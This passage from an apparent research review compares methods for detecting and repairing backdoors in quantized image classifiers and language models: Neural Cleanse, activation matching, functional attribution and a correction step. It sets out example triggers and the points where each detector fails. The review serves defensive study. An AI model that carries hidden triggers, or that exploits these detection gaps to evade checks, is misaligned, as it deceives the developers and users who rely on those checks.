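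Every success came from one method, Neural Cleanse. For each possible answer, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the classifier give that answer to every image. A backdoor provides a shortcut to the planted answer, so that answer should need an unusually small patch. In the full-precision photograph classifier, the planted answer needed a patch of size 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 for all ten answers. The gap was more than four times the typical deviation of 15.4. At 8 bits, the search returned a size of 27.9 for every answer, so none stood out.

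Pandey and Ye think that rounding made the search landscape too uneven for the method to follow. A simpler possible explanation is that the search received no useful information from the classifier. Neural Cleanse needs gradients, which show how a small change in the image would change the output, and PyTorch's 8-bit operations generally don't provide them. This would also explain the ten identical results. The 4-bit copies ran in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic with rounded weights, which does provide gradients, and the method still worked on traffic signs. Testing an 8-bit copy with rounded weights in 32-bit arithmetic would show which explanation is right.

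The other methods may have failed more because of the images they were given than because of quantization. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for triggered examples in the data, and STRIP checks whether the model's prediction for an input stays the same when that input is blended with other images. The published procedure gives each method the model and a set of clean images. If those were the only images, these three methods had no triggered examples to find. All three also failed at full precision. Fine-Pruning, which looks for neurons that stay inactive on clean images, also failed every time.

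The fall from 20% to 0% is therefore based on one method and two classifiers, both with the same simple trigger. Pandey and Ye also give no results for clean classifiers, so their study doesn't show how often Neural Cleanse would wrongly flag one as backdoored.

They recommend running backdoor detectors before quantization, then monitoring predictions, calibration and accuracy for signs that a dormant backdoor has activated, but they did not test this monitoring. On their own classifiers, accuracy would have shown no change at 8 bits and a collapse at 4 bits on photographs, though the backdoor was present in both cases. Monitoring makes more sense for planted behaviour that compression switches on, because a detector can't observe it by testing the full-precision model's answers. A careful check would cover both the full-precision and compressed models.

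### Looking inside the model

Two methods from 2026 use the model's internals and gave much better results on language models. Their main experiments did not include compressed models.

Haselhorst and colleagues train a second model that they trust, called the anchor, to reproduce the suspect model's internal activations on thousands of ordinary prompts. The anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden behaviour, because the training prompts don't include the trigger. Prompts on which the two models' activations still differ a lot are worth investigating.

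Researchers tested eight language models with backdoors, four of their own and four from others. In all eight, prompts containing the trigger scored, on average, 7 to 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. More usefully, prompts that were only related to the trigger often had high scores too. One model's backdoor was triggered when people expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above normal, although they didn't activate the backdoor.

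This partly avoids the problem of rare triggers, because a test set is far more likely to include a question about Harry Potter than a declaration of obsession. Srivastava assumes that a model shows no sign of a backdoor without the trigger, which may be true of its answers but not of its activations.

The advantage disappears when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles it. The method also ranks groups of prompts but doesn't determine whether the model has a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues count a group as unusual if it is in the top 5%, so about 26 of their 518 groups will count as unusual for any model, including a clean one. Someone has to read those prompts and decide whether they point to a backdoor. A few of the groups were also written to be close to a trigger, which makes the test somewhat easier than a real investigation. Haselhorst and colleagues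 warn that a clean result doesn't prove that the model has no hidden behaviour.

The anchor has to be a model that the checker has independent reason to trust. The obvious choice for a compressed model is its original, which may not meet this requirement. If the original has the same backdoor, the difference between the two models may vanish.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead examines inputs one at a time while the model is in use. The method makes many small random changes to the weights and records how each one affects the loss, which measures how improbable the model finds a given answer. The loss on a normal input tends to rise and fall with the loss on a small set of trusted examples, because the model processes them in similar ways. The model processes a triggered input differently, so the loss on that input moves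 more independently.

On backdoored versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, this method separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUC between 0.98 and 1.00. One backdoor activated only when a user's biography implied that the user was a software engineer. On that backdoor, four methods based on activations had AUCs of 0.45 to 0.76, compared with 0.98 for the new method. These figures exclude inputs on which the backdoor failed to activate when triggered or activated without its trigger.

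A detector with an AUC near 1 can still raise many false alarms when triggers are rare. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest, as one option, a threshold that flags 5% of the trusted examples. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, that threshold would raise about 500 false alarms for every trigger. A much stricter threshold might work well, but the AUC alone doesn't show how many triggers it would miss. The method also can't help before deployment unless someone tests an input that contains the trigger.

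| Method | What the checker needs | What it was tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five detectors, in Pandey and Ye | The model's internals and clean images | Two image classifiers at 32, 8 and 4 bits | Detected 20%, 0% and 10%, with no false-alarm rate |
| Activation matching, in Haselhorst and colleagues | The suspect's activations, a trusted anchor and ordinary prompts | Eight backdoored language models, not compressed | Trigger prompts stood out in all eight |
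| Functional attribution, in Lyons Keenan and colleagues | The weights and a small set of trusted examples | Image classifiers and two language models, not compressed | AUC of 0.98 to 1.00 on the language models |

Functional attribution could run into the same obstacle as Neural Cleanse, because it needs gradients from the suspect model, which real 8-bit software may not supply. A checker could convert the compressed weights back to ordinary numbers and test that version, as Pandey and Ye did at 4 bits, but it might not behave exactly like the deployed model. Activation matching should be easier to apply to a compressed suspect because it needs gradients only from the anchor.

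### Repairing a model without knowing whether it has a backdoor

An alternative to detecting planted behaviour that appears only after quantization is to correct the quantized model. Seo and colleagues run 50 ordinary prompts through it and, for many of the calculations inside the network, compare the result with what the full-precision weights would have produced from the same input. They find the directions in which the two results differ most, then add a small correction that restores the full-precision result in those directions.

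In the tests where planted behaviour had reached 68%, the full correction reduced it to 0.3%, and a smaller version that kept only 32 directions reduced it to 6.9%. Across four other models and three other attacks, the full correction left less than 4% in most cases and 11% in the worst. It didn't noticeably harm clean models, so a developer could apply it without first deciding whether a model was suspicious. The full version increased the average model's memory from 2.81 to 4.90 gigabytes, losing much of the saving from quantization, while the smaller version increased it to only 2.90 gigabytes.

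The repair requires both sets of weights, so someone who has only the compressed file cannot use it. It also assumes that the full-precision model behaves well. If the original has a backdoor, restoring its calculations would restore the backdoor too. Seo and colleagues did not test the repair against attackers who designed their model to defeat it.
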